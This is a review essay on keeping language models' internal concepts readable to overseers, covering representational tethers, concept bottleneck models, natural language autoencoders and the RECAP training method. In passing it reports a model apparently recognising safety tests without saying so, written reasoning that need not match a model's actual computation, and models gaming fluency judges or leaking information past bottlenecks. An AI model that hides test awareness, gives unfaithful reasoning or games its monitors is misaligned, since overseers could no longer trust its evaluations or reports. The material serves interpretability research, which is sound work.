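# Keeping a model's internal concepts tied to human-readable ones while it is in use

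## Internal concepts, a fixed human reference and a model in use

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. As training adjusts these weights, the network develops internal concepts, which are its own ways of classifying things. Ordinary training does little to make these concepts match the ones people use, so someone overseeing the network may be unable to understand them.

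One family of proposals would tie a network's internal concepts, while the network is in use, to a reference that humans defined and the network cannot change, such as a body of written text, a list of named concepts or a set of brain recordings. Two rival approaches drop that constraint. Researchers can leave the network as it is and translate its internal state, or they can study what it learned without ever deploying it as an agent, a system that takes actions in the world.

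### What happens inside a language model

Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks for help with the English. One sentence reads "I am accountant since six years." Anyone who has learned some German will guess that it is the applicant's first language, though the letter never mentions it.

The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that predicts text. The software cuts the letter into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list using the lists for earlier words, so the numbers at "years" come to reflect the "since" before it. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model scores each token y in its vocabulary by multiplying the final activation h entry by entry with a stored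 list W_y and adding up the results, written ℓ_y = h·W_y. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next. Computing the scores from the input is called a forward pass, and a reply of two hundred tokens usually takes about two hundred of them.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a model that predicts the next token it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens of the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of one half on the right token costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in ten costs 2.30. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over and over. Researchers who want something besides good prediction can add a loss term, so that training minimises L + λR,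 where R measures whatever they want less of and λ sets how much prediction accuracy they will give up to get it.

In deployment, when people use the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model computes new activations in the forward passes for each request. A loss term acts on the model only during training. Its effects may persist in the weights, but nothing enforces them when the model processes a new and unusual letter unless the developers have also built a mechanism for this into the forward pass.

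### Concepts, probes and bottlenecks

During the forward pass over the cover letter, the model's activations may carry the information that the writer is a German speaker. That information would be a concept in the sense used here. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds.

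Schut and colleagues also assume, as much of the field does, that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, the direction for "German speaker" might be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation at "years" might be h = (2, 5, 1). The concept's score would then be v·h = 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A letter by a native English speaker might score close to zero. Adding three times v to the activation, an edit called a concept intervention, would raise the score from 2 to 5, and the model might then start explaining its corrections in German. Schut and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong and that their method may miss concepts with some other shape, but researchers have used the assumption to extract a wide range of concepts from networks.

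Oversight requires both a direction inside the model and a human-readable description of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a pair consisting of the variable that the model computes with and the description that a human sees. The description can fail to match the variable. For example, a direction labeled "German speaker" might respond to any missing article, in which case letters by Polish and Russian speakers would activate it too.

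The most common tool for finding such directions is the probe. Researchers gather letters by writers whose first language they know, run the model on them, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier that predicts the language from those activations. If the classifier also works on new letters, the writer's first language can be decoded from the activations. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property altogether. A chatbot could well correct "since six years" without relying on the writer's first language.

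A bottleneck avoids this difficulty by construction, because it is a layer through which all the information that the model uses must pass. It works like a note written by someone who has read a letter, for someone else who must reply from the note alone. Whatever the note leaves out cannot affect the reply. However, a network can also have a residual channel, which is the part of an activation that no named concept accounts for but that still reaches the output. The named concepts then no longer capture everything that affects the output.

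### What an overseer can miss

A model's output may leave out a concept that people have a word for, such as the applicant's first language. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an experiment close to the cover-letter case. The researchers collected English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to identify each writer's native language. They worded the request in 32 ways. In one condition the model received the essay, and in the other it received only written descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that essay. The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in text and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Under almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than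 with the essay. The describing model had extra training, so some of the gain may come from its own guesses. Still, the natural reading is that the activations carried more information about the writer's language than the model's direct answers revealed.

Undisclosed information matters more when it concerns oversight itself. Developers test the safety of their models in staged scenarios, and good behaviour there is weaker evidence of safety if the model has recognised that the scenario is staged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether its model Claude takes destructive actions while coding, descriptions of the activations showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote anything to that effect. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under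 1% of real conversations with users who had opted in to the use of their data for training.

The contrast is suggestive, but "awareness" may be too strong a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation that encoded only the prompt's artificial look, or the formatting typical of benchmarks, would vary in the same way between tests and real use.

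Asking the model to write out its reasoning does not solve this problem either. Madsen and colleagues stress that standard training does not tie the written reasoning to the computation that produces the answer. A model can therefore write a plausible explanation but reach its answer another way.

In all these cases, an overseer could understand the missing information if it were written down. Oversight is harder when people lack the concept altogether. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that some machine concepts have no human counterpart. They expect even concepts that seem shared, such as sentiment or code quality, to differ on close inspection. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in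 2016. The move surprised expert observers, and Hewitt and colleagues think it may reflect a general pattern that humans had not thought of.

People can sometimes learn such concepts. Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and four top grandmasters became better at finding the program's moves after studying example positions. The study relied on a purpose-built method and some of the strongest players alive, so its result may not carry over to an ordinary overseer reading along as a model works.

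Tying a model to human-readable concepts seems much better suited to the case of the unmentioned first language than to move 37. The right words already exist for the first language, and the method has to get the model to write them. For move 37, a fixed vocabulary would force the model to describe the idea at length, approximate it badly or do without it.

### Three questions for sorting the methods

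The human reference for the cover letter could be ordinary English ("the writer is probably a German speaker"), an entry in a list of named concepts ("first language German: 0.9"), or a pattern of brain activity resembling that of a person who notices an accent. This choice limits what an overseer could read. For example, an overseer can't learn the writer's first language from a list that has no entry for it. English can express nearly anything, but the description may be too long for anyone to have time to read.

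Developers can hold the model to the reference in several ways. They can add a loss term to penalise activations that are not preserved when translated into English and back. They can build in a bottleneck layer that passes on only the scores of named concepts. Or they can overwrite the activation during the forward pass with a version rebuilt from its translation, so that the later layers receive from that point only what the translation carried. The loss term discourages untranslatable content, whereas a strict bottleneck or an overwritten activation is meant to block it. Some methods do not constrain the model. A natural language autoencoder, for example, describes the activations of a frozen copy of the model, whose weights and behaviour stay unchanged.

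People or monitors might use the readable layer during training, in an audit before release, in the seconds before a reply goes out, or afterwards in the logs. The timing hardly matters for a cover letter. But if an agent is about to delete a company's files, a check before the action can prevent the damage, while a log can only help explain it. Two methods with the same reference and the same constraint can therefore give very different levels of protection, depending on when the readable layer is used.

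### The map in *From Found to Designed*

Shani's position paper *From Found to Designed* (July 2026) offers the most systematic recent classification of methods in this area. Shani criticizes researchers for mostly discovering concepts in finished language models when they could be designing them in. The classification has two axes. The first is the source of the conceptual structure: internally induced methods derive concepts from the model's own representations, while externally grounded methods take them from human-defined resources such as knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the relations between them). The second is the stage at which the structure enters.

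- **Objective.** The concepts shape what the model learns to predict. Shani regards this as comparatively cheap, but the resulting architecture stays opaque.
- **Architecture.** The concepts are explicit parts of the computation, so people can address and edit them. This is the more invasive option.
- **Inference.** Conceptual structure guides the finished model as it generates text, for instance by grouping candidate tokens into concepts or by steering its reasoning along a knowledge graph. The model itself needs little change, but answers take longer.
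- **Post-hoc interpretation.** Researchers look for concepts in a model that has already finished training. They need no architectural commitment, and they get the weakest assurance that what they find is really there. Shani cites evidence that only a fraction of the features one popular method finds will reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

Shani finds comparatively little work at the inference stage, on either the internal or the external side, and calls this surprising because explicit concepts would seem most useful when a model is generating an answer. Shani also describes work on externally grounded objectives as sparse, since existing methods mostly supply facts about entities and word meanings and do not supervise the concepts themselves. Training a model so that its activations translate into a human representation would roughly belong in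 this category.

Shani calls the entries illustrative and the grid almost certainly incomplete, so "thin" is an informed impression rather than a count. The stage at which concepts enter a model is also not the same as the time at which anyone oversees it. For example, a layer of named concepts is built into the architecture during design, but it operates in every forward pass, and a monitor could read it live. Conversely, the inference row covers methods that improve or structure a model's output, whether or not anyone is watching. The map therefore helps with the first two sorting questions but leaves the third mostly open. It also cannot be used to rank the approaches because, as Shani notes, no shared benchmark compares methods across the stages.

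### Four positions

The disagreement is among four positions. Paul Bricman proposed representational tethers, which would train a model to keep its activations translatable into a human representation and back. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built named concepts into the computation of a language model, Steerling-8B. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), the Anthropic team that developed these autoencoders, make the case for translating an unmodified model. Microscope AI, the proposal to learn from a model without deploying it to act, comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* as his own interpretation of Olah's thinking, and added that Olah thought the approach unlikely to be competitive with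 agents.

| Position | Who holds it | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Train for translatability | Paul Bricman | Training can push a model towards concepts that survive translation into human terms and back, which lets people oversee it during use. |
| Build named concepts in | Madsen and colleagues | Explanations are dependable when named concepts are part of the computation, and the cost in capability does not grow with scale. |
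| Leave the model alone and translate | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A separate pair of models can learn to describe an unmodified model's activations in informative, readable text. |
| Extract once | Chris Olah, as Hubinger presents him | People can inspect what a predictive model has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without building an agent. |

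## Training a model so that its concepts translate into human terms

Most tools for understanding a neural network try to describe its concepts without changing them. In *Hypothesis Subspace*, his 2022 series of alignment proposals from the Refine research programme, Bricman suggested changing the concepts. His representational tethers would do this during training, so that an overseer could later follow the model's thinking while it works.

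Bricman makes three assumptions:

- Thoughts are patterns of brain activity. With enough recordings of that activity, matched to what people were seeing or hearing at the time, researchers could reconstruct the thoughts.
- The model has a bottleneck layer, which is a fairly short list of numbers.
- Nobody will write down an exact definition of human values before very powerful AI arrives. Developers will have to make do with an approximate measure of them.

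The assumption about values explains why he wants to shape the model's concepts and not only its behaviour. He hopes a model that thinks in roughly human categories will also form a more accurate idea of what people want. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to develop such categories by itself, but the proposal doesn't depend on that, because training would enforce them.

The bottleneck matters most for oversight, because without one the model could use information that never appears in the translation. Ordinary language models have no bottleneck layer, since each new word can draw on the activations of all the earlier ones. Developers would have to build one in.

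A chatbot already turns its activations into text when it writes a reply, but the reply can leave out much of what they contain. A tether would also require the text to contain enough information to reconstruct the activations.

### Adequacy and fluency

A translator network T turns h, the activation at the word "years" in the cover letter, into an English sentence, z = T(h). A second network, B, receives only the sentence and estimates the original activation as ĥ = B(z). Developers train both networks while training the model, so they don't have to build a tool for reading its activations afterwards.

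Bricman borrows two measures from machine translation. Adequacy is how well the translation preserves the original, which here means how close ĥ is to h. Fluency is how closely z resembles what humans produce. A Chinese translation of an English sentence can be accurate but stilted, or elegant but wrong, and achieving both gets harder as the content becomes more complex.

The training objective would then be

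L = L_task + α‖h − ĥ‖² + β·F(z)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its back-translation, and F is a penalty that grows as z becomes less like human material. For English, F could be the loss that a language model trained on human writing gives to the sentence. The weights α and β set how much adequacy and fluency count. Bricman described all this in words, and the formula is a reconstruction from his description.

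Suppose h carries the information that the writer is probably a German speaker and that the tense is wrong. T might spell out the activation in binary, using "yes" for one and "no" for zero. It might write "Someone is applying for a job." Or it might write "Probably a German speaker, wrong tense with 'since'." With invented numbers for the errors, the part of the loss that comes from translation would be:

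| Translation | Adequacy error | Fluency penalty | Total if α = 1, β = 1 | Total if α = 1, β = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary code | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Fluent but lossy | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.05 | 1.1 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the balanced translation has the lowest total. If fluency has little weight, the binary code has the lowest total, although no overseer could read it. If adequacy has little weight, training settles on the pleasant sentence that leaves out the applicant's first language. With α fixed at 1, the balanced translation has the lowest total for any β between about 0.13 and 5. Developers of a real model would have to find a workable range by trial, if one exists.

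Training on this objective changes the model itself as well as the translation. Suppose a model with alien concepts has a task loss of 2.0 and the balanced translation above, for a total of 4.5 when both translation weights are 1. A model with more human concepts predicts slightly worse, with a task loss of 2.3, but translates better, with an adequacy error of 0.4 and a fluency penalty of 1.0. Its total is 3.7, so training moves towards the human concepts. If both weights fall to 0.1, the totals become 2.25 for the alien concepts and 2.44 for the human ones, so training favours the alien concepts. Bricman accepts that a model might sacrifice the translation terms for the main goal in this way. One remedy he considers is to make human approval the goal and have the overseers read the translated thoughts before deciding whether the model may carry out its plan.

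Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders use the same pair of translators but leave the model frozen. If one of the model's concepts has no good English description, training can only improve the description. A tether trains the model itself toward concepts that translate well.

### Overwriting the activation

Because a loss term only discourages bad translation, Bricman also suggests replacing h with ĥ during the forward pass. As long as the bottleneck holds, if the English sentence left out the applicant's first language, the later layers would not have it either. Any content the model needs for its task must then survive the round trip through English, so the task loss itself rewards adequacy.

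Developers could overwrite every activation at the bottleneck or only some of them. Overwriting only some would let the model compute with untranslatable concepts between overwrites, and would presumably reduce performance less. It would also leave gaps in an overseer's record.

Overwriting would leave the binary code in the table unchanged, because its adequacy error is zero. Only the fluency penalty discourages the code, and Bricman regards that penalty as the brittle part of the scheme. A squared distance is easy to compute, but fluency is measured by an imperfect language model, whose errors a capable model could learn to exploit. The translators might also settle on fluent wording that doesn't mean what it appears to mean, for instance by swapping "red" and "blue" throughout.

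Tethering to text is also difficult in practice because words are discrete, and gradient descent needs small changes in the activation to produce small changes in the loss. Developers would have to train through a continuous approximation of words or use reinforcement learning, which is usually noisier.

### Why the reference has to stay fixed

A model's concepts can be made to resemble human ones by changing either the model or the humans. If the fluency penalty compared the translations with whatever people were currently writing, a widely used chatbot could lower its loss by shifting how people write. Bricman avoids this by defining the human side through a static dataset of text or brain recordings, which he compares to tying the tether to a fixed place.

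The same choice has the drawback that human writing from before a certain date contains only the distinctions people had drawn by then. He expects a model to draw finer distinctions than a fixed dataset contains as it becomes more capable.

### Brain recordings, written language or a new code

The original version of the proposal translates activations into patterns of human brain activity. Bricman argues that, given unlimited data, recordings of brain activity would represent human thought better than language does, because people put only part of what they think into words. But he estimated that public datasets covered only about 30,000 participants, each recorded for a short time. Data were still scarce four years later. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses two collections that it describes as among the largest available per person, with 1,211 and 4,028 brain images per participant.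 A model that measures the fluency of "neural" translations would have much less data to learn from than one that measures the fluency of English.

Even if the model's activity were translated perfectly into human brain activity, an overseer couldn't read the thoughts off a recording. He considers stimulating the overseer's brain to reproduce the translated pattern, so that the person would experience the model's thought, but concedes that present stimulation methods are far too crude. Brains also differ from person to person. No one could keep up if a day of the model's activity became a week of human brain activity.

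He considers written language by far the most realistic reference. The model would have to translate its thoughts into English partway through its processing, so that people could read them and perhaps edit them in place. Researchers also have far more experience with automated tools for text, which could scan the translations for problems. The main worry is volume, since the text from one second of processing might take an hour to read. Even short text can be incomprehensible, as a passage from a modern biochemistry textbook would be to a sixteenth-century scribe. Limiting length or banning specialist language would help the reader but restrict what the model could think.

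The remaining option is for people to learn a new language. Developers would push the bottleneck activation to be sparse, with most of its numbers at zero, and then replace continuous values with entries from a finite codebook, which works like a vocabulary. They would also encourage the later layers to combine neighbouring symbols. The symbols would differ in colour and orientation so that people could easily tell them apart. People would learn the code by watching which symbols appear with which inputs and outputs, and Bricman suggests that children might be especially good at it.

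In this version, unlike the others, training would determine what the symbols mean, so humans would adapt to the model's concepts. That could be useful for a concept like move 37, which has no ready English name. But the code is not a fixed human reference, so unless developers also tie it to text or brain data, it would not limit how strange the model's concepts may become.

### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

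Researchers have since tested part of the idea, whether training can push a network's concepts towards human ones without ruining the network. The cleanest evidence comes from image models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a large set of human answers to odd-one-out questions, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. The journal version appeared in *Nature* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025).

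Each answer shows which two pictures the person found most alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation of an existing image model's activations, x′ = Wx + b, so that the similarities between transformed activations matched people's choices, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" chose the same odd one out as people did in 61.7% of cases. The highest achievable score was about 66.7%, because people often disagree. The researchers then used the teacher to label a much larger set of photographs, and fine-tuned other image models, the "students", on those labels.

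The student's loss compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern, and the teacher gives lizard and dog an 80% chance of being the closest pair, with 10% for each of the others. The student's activations initially give similarities of 1 for lizard and dog, 2 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. The training program raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, which yields probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

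Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's. It comes to 0.77 in this invented case. If training changes the similarities to 2, 0 and 0, the student's probabilities become 79%, 11% and 11%, and the loss drops almost to zero. A further term keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it doesn't lose what it already knew.

For example, one of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds. After the fine-tuning, it placed them near other animals.

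To test the fine-tuned student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. On questions that compare very different kinds of things, the original models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the students 66% to 69%. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The students scored higher because they had learned the typical answer, which any one person sometimes departs from, so their score doesn't show that they understood the pictures better than people do. Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people hesitated from almost zero to about 0.5.

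The fine-tuning also made the models more useful. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave them one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a collection of photographs that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This strengthens the case for tethers, because a model that learns from limited data may benefit from human categories. But in image classification humans supply both the task and the correct answers, so the gains are weaker evidence about a system that already outperforms humans, such as AlphaZero.

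The researchers also warn that people differ across cultures and that human judgement is full of errors, so developers may not want a perfect match.

### Training speech models on brain recordings

Other researchers have fine-tuned models on brain data, but to advance neuroscience and improve speech models rather than for oversight. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) used two small speech models of 90 million parameters each. Their data came from people who listened to autobiographical stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. The scanner took one image every two seconds.

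For each image, the speech model received ten seconds of audio and predicted the response at about 30,000 points in the brain's auditory and language areas. The loss was the squared error. Moussa and Toneva trained on the three participants who had listened longest, at about 16 hours each, and adjusted well under 1% of the model's parameters. Earlier work, such as *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), trained a separate model for each participant because people's brains differ in size and shape. Moussa and Toneva instead mapped all the participants' brains onto a common surface.

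They then measured brain alignment, which is how well a linear function of the model's activations predicts brain responses to a story the model was not trained on. The fine-tuned models needed about a fifth of the usual data to match the original models' best result, and with all the data their alignment was up to 50% higher. The reduction in data was about the same for people whose recordings were not used in training. Alignment also improved for 16 listeners from a different dataset. The fine-tuned models did at least as well as the originals on two speech tasks.

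*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) provides similar evidence. ECoG, or electrocorticography, records electrical activity from electrodes placed on the brain. If training a model on fMRI, which tracks blood flow, makes it better at predicting these electrical signals, the model has probably learned something about the brain and not just about the scanner.

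These results make the brain-based version of the proposal seem less far-fetched than it did in 2022, but they cover only a small part of it. In the earlier example of an activation with three numbers, h = (2, 5, 1), the first number might predict brain activity very well while the other two carried something with no human counterpart. Brain alignment would be high, but an overseer would still miss most of the activation. A tether would require a mapping from the brain pattern back to all three numbers, which Moussa and Toneva had no reason to train.

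Odd-one-out training has the same gap. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), which sets out common terms for this field, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. A model can agree with people about which things are alike and still make other distinctions that nobody has asked about.

### RECAP: keeping chosen content decodable

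RECAP is a method for training language models with the explicit aim of making oversight easier. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) starts from the problem that translating a frozen model's activation may miss some information, either because the activation lacks it or because it is in a form that the translation doesn't pick up. RECAP trains the model to keep selected information where a simple probe can find it.

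The developers first choose the content. Then they attach small linear classifiers, called heads, to a middle layer, and train the heads and the model together on

L = L_LM + w·L_heads(h, y)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, y is the correct answer about the chosen content, h is the activation and w is a weight. In the cover-letter case, y might record whether the writer's first language is German. If the heads can't tell from h, the loss rises, and the gradient changes the model as well as the heads. The fixed human reference is therefore a list of questions whose answers the developers already know.

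A model and a head trained together might develop an encoding that only that head can decode. Dingeto therefore reports decodability from new probes, fitted after training without using the heads.

The first experiments used small models trained from scratch on artificial stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the story had mentioned the name, place and object but before it mentioned the activity and ending. In all five runs with RECAP, new probes decoded the chosen content perfectly. The heads decoded nothing about the activity or ending, which the model hadn't seen yet.

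Dingeto also trained new natural language autoencoders on these models. The autoencoders' descriptions stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. With ordinary training, descriptions of partly decodable slots had been right only 15% to 26% of the time. So making the information easier to decode also helped separate autoencoders describe it.

### RECAP on a real language model

The artificial stories have tiny vocabularies, so the result might not carry over to ordinary text. Dingeto next continued training Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens of general text. The main targets were common content words, and the heads had to predict from the activation which of these words had appeared in the last 64 tokens.

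The results are given as AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher value to a random passage that contains the word than to a random passage that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For lists of 8 and 64 words, probes on the RECAP models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on models trained the same way without heads. Prediction loss rose only slightly for short lists.

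With a list of 512 words, the heads at first reached a low loss, but new probes could decode nothing extra. Most of the words are absent from most passages, so the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time. The low training loss alone could have misled a developer into thinking the model had become readable. When Dingeto gave the rare positive cases more weight, the probes reached 0.97 to 0.99.

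Written descriptions improved too, but much less than the probes. A word in a description counted as true if it occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. On RECAP models, 44% to 46% of the stated words were true, against about 6% or less without RECAP. A probe that found the same share of the words present would have been right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger describing model, direct rewards for true statements and several other changes, but none closed the gap. For now, tying a model's concepts to a list of yes-or-no questions seems to work much better than tying them to free text, although Bricman thought free text was the most realistic version.

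The benefit also did not extend to words outside the chosen list, which were no more decodable than in the comparison models. In a test of whether probes could tell true claims about such words from false ones, the RECAP model scored 0.66 and the comparison model 0.70, a difference within the margin of error. RECAP thus helps an overseer answer only questions that someone thought of in advance, whereas a representational tether is meant to cover everything in the activation.

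The effect fades if training continues without the heads. After 250 further training steps, the AUC on one group of chosen words had dropped from 0.98 to 0.83, and after 2,000 steps it was 0.79, close to the comparison model's 0.77. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved more of it, at 0.85. Developers who fine-tune a model before release would therefore have to keep supervising the chosen content. (This is a different problem from the drift of old probes, which can stop working although the information is still there.)

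### When training erases what it cannot translate

Dingeto also tested a more general objective, which needs no list of questions and moves each activation towards its own reconstruction. This is the nearest published test of Bricman's adequacy term. At every strength tested, the training removed slot values that probes could previously decode, while perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, stayed the same. New probes also failed, so the information had left the activation rather than moved to another direction within it.

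For example, suppose an activation holds one number for a story's name and one for its place, h = (3, 2), and the translation conveys only the name, so the reconstruction is ĥ = (3, 0). The squared error is 4. The translators could reduce it by learning to convey the place, but the model can also reduce it by shrinking the second number. Shrinking it from 2 to 1 cuts the error to 1, and shrinking it to 0 makes the reconstruction perfect, but then the activation no longer holds the place. Dingeto gives essentially this explanation, saying that a reconstruction loses part of the activation and that making the two more alike removes that part from the activation too.

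RECAP avoids the problem because its targets come from outside the model. The heads must predict the true place, so the model can't lower their loss by discarding information about it.

Perplexity may have stayed the same because the model had no further use for the erased values, in which case an overseer loses little. Some of those values, such as the place, play no part in the story after the point where Dingeto read the activation. Alternatively, the model may still have been able to get the values from its activations at earlier words. The overseer would then see a faithful translation of one activation while the model used information from another.

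This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the adequacy term alone in an ordinary language model. A low adequacy error doesn't show that a model has become readable, because the model may have less to translate at that point. A fluency penalty probably wouldn't help, because "Someone is applying for a job" is already fluent, and a stricter demand for natural English leaves less room for detail.

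Dingeto's result is much weaker evidence against Bricman's full 2022 proposal, which assumed a bottleneck and recommended overwriting. Dingeto describes neither in this experiment. With both in place, the later layers would receive only the back-translation. If the model needed the story's place to predict the next words, erasing it would raise the task loss, and the gradient would push the model to convey it instead. Any information that training still erased couldn't affect the output through another route, so the erasure would reduce the model's abilities more than the overseer's view of them. The experiment was also small, using eight-layer models trained on template stories, and Dingeto doesn't report how much accuracy the probes lost.

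Bricman noted that researchers could try parts of his proposal on existing models. The most informative version now would overwrite the activations at a true bottleneck throughout training, then fit new probes there and in the earlier layers. If content disappeared from the bottleneck but the model's output still depended on it, the bottleneck would have a leak. If the content survived but the text didn't convey it to a human reader, the fluency penalty would have failed.

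## Building named concepts into the model's computation

A representational tether lets a network form its own concepts and uses training to push them towards ones that translate well into human-readable concepts. Other researchers start with a list of named concepts, give each one a fixed place in the network, and make the network compute its output from the values it puts there.

An overseer doesn't have to trust a separate tool to interpret the network, because the network itself uses the concept values that the overseer sees. But someone has to choose the list of concepts, find examples of each one, and decide what happens to information that fits none of them.

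### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, and most of the work that followed dealt with images. In the notation of Madsen and colleagues, one function φ turns the input x into a list of concept scores c, and a second function ψ computes the answer y from those scores:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

Suppose an employer screens cover letters with such a model, using only two concepts, relevant experience and written English. The letter with "since six years" scores 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. If ψ is a weighted sum with weights 2 and 3, the result is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.5, below the pass mark of 3. A recruiter who finds 0.3 too harsh for one slip can raise it to 0.6, which brings the result to 3.4 and gets the applicant an interview.

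The edit has a predictable effect because ψ receives only the two scores. In an ordinary network, changing an activation along one direction may have little effect, since later layers can get the same information from elsewhere.

Every training example needs the correct answer y and also the correct value of each concept. Training then uses two losses, which developers can combine as

L = L_answer(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ·L_concept(φ(x), c)

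The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concept scores. If people have labelled the letter as showing relevant experience, a score of 0.8 for that concept adds −log 0.8 = 0.22 nats to the loss, and a score of 0.3 adds 1.20 nats. The human labels are fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by changing them.

However, it can lower the first term by encoding extra information in the scores, which is called leakage. One safeguard is to train ψ on the correct concept values instead of the predicted ones, so that ψ never learns to use the extra information.

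### Concept bottlenecks for sorting text

Labelling every concept in every example by hand is expensive, so for a long time the method wasn't used on large collections of text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues automated most of the labelling in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

The researchers started with a pretrained language model and a classification task, such as deciding whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. They used ChatGPT to generate concepts typical of each category, 248 in total for the Yelp reviews. A separate sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, scored how closely each review matched each concept. The researchers used these scores as labels to train the bottleneck layer. They then trained a linear layer to pick the category from the concept scores,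 with a penalty that favours using few concepts.

Sun and colleagues removed negative scores before the final layer because a negative score is ambiguous. For the concept "friendly service", it could mean that the service was rude or that the review never mentions service.

The embedding model makes mistakes, so a correction step set a concept's label to zero if the concept came from the list for negative reviews and the review was positive. With this correction, accuracy on four datasets was within 0.6 percentage points of a conventionally fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two. Without it, the concept models were less accurate than the conventional model by about 1 to 5 points.

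Some of the accuracy recovered by that correction may come from adding the review's overall sentiment, which the model is meant to predict, to the concept scores. A positive review can praise the food and complain about the bill, but the correction would still set its label for "overpriced" to zero. The layer then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall" than to "overpriced".

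Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, including a chatbot intended to detect toxic requests and let people steer its replies. They report that it performs about as well as standard models.

### Inserting concepts into a finished model

Developers with a working model may not want to rebuild it. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) split a trained model in two and insert a layer of concept scores between the parts.

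To find the direction for a concept, they feed its name or definition through the first part of the model and scale the resulting activation to length 1. Stacking these directions as the rows of a matrix M gives all the concept scores for an activation h at once, as M·h. A second fixed matrix M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns the scores back into an activation. The rest of the model continues from

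ĥ = M⁺M·h

In the earlier example with three numbers, the activation at "years" was h = (2, 5, 1) and the direction for "German speaker" was v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If that were the only concept on the list, the score would be 2 and the rebuilt activation would be 2v = (1.2, 0, 1.6), so the later layers would never receive the 5 in h. Rebuilding the activation this way is very close to Bricman's idea of overwriting it with its back-translation, but it uses a list of concepts instead of English.

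The later layers have to adapt to the missing information. Bidusa and Markovitch train them to reproduce the original model's activations at each stage, a step they call welding. They keep the earlier layers frozen because the concept directions came from those layers and would no longer represent the same concepts if the layers changed.

An algorithm chooses the concepts from Wikipedia's graph of categories. It starts at the top and looks for subcategories whose scores vary more from text to text than their parent category's, since a concept that scores the same on every text gives the model little information. This method doesn't need another language model to write the list, but a category that separates texts well is not necessarily one an overseer would want to read. The list for Yelp reviews includes "Cuisine" and "Nightlife", but also separate entries for salt, chocolate and potato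 museums. Bidusa and Markovitch didn't test whether people find the scores understandable.

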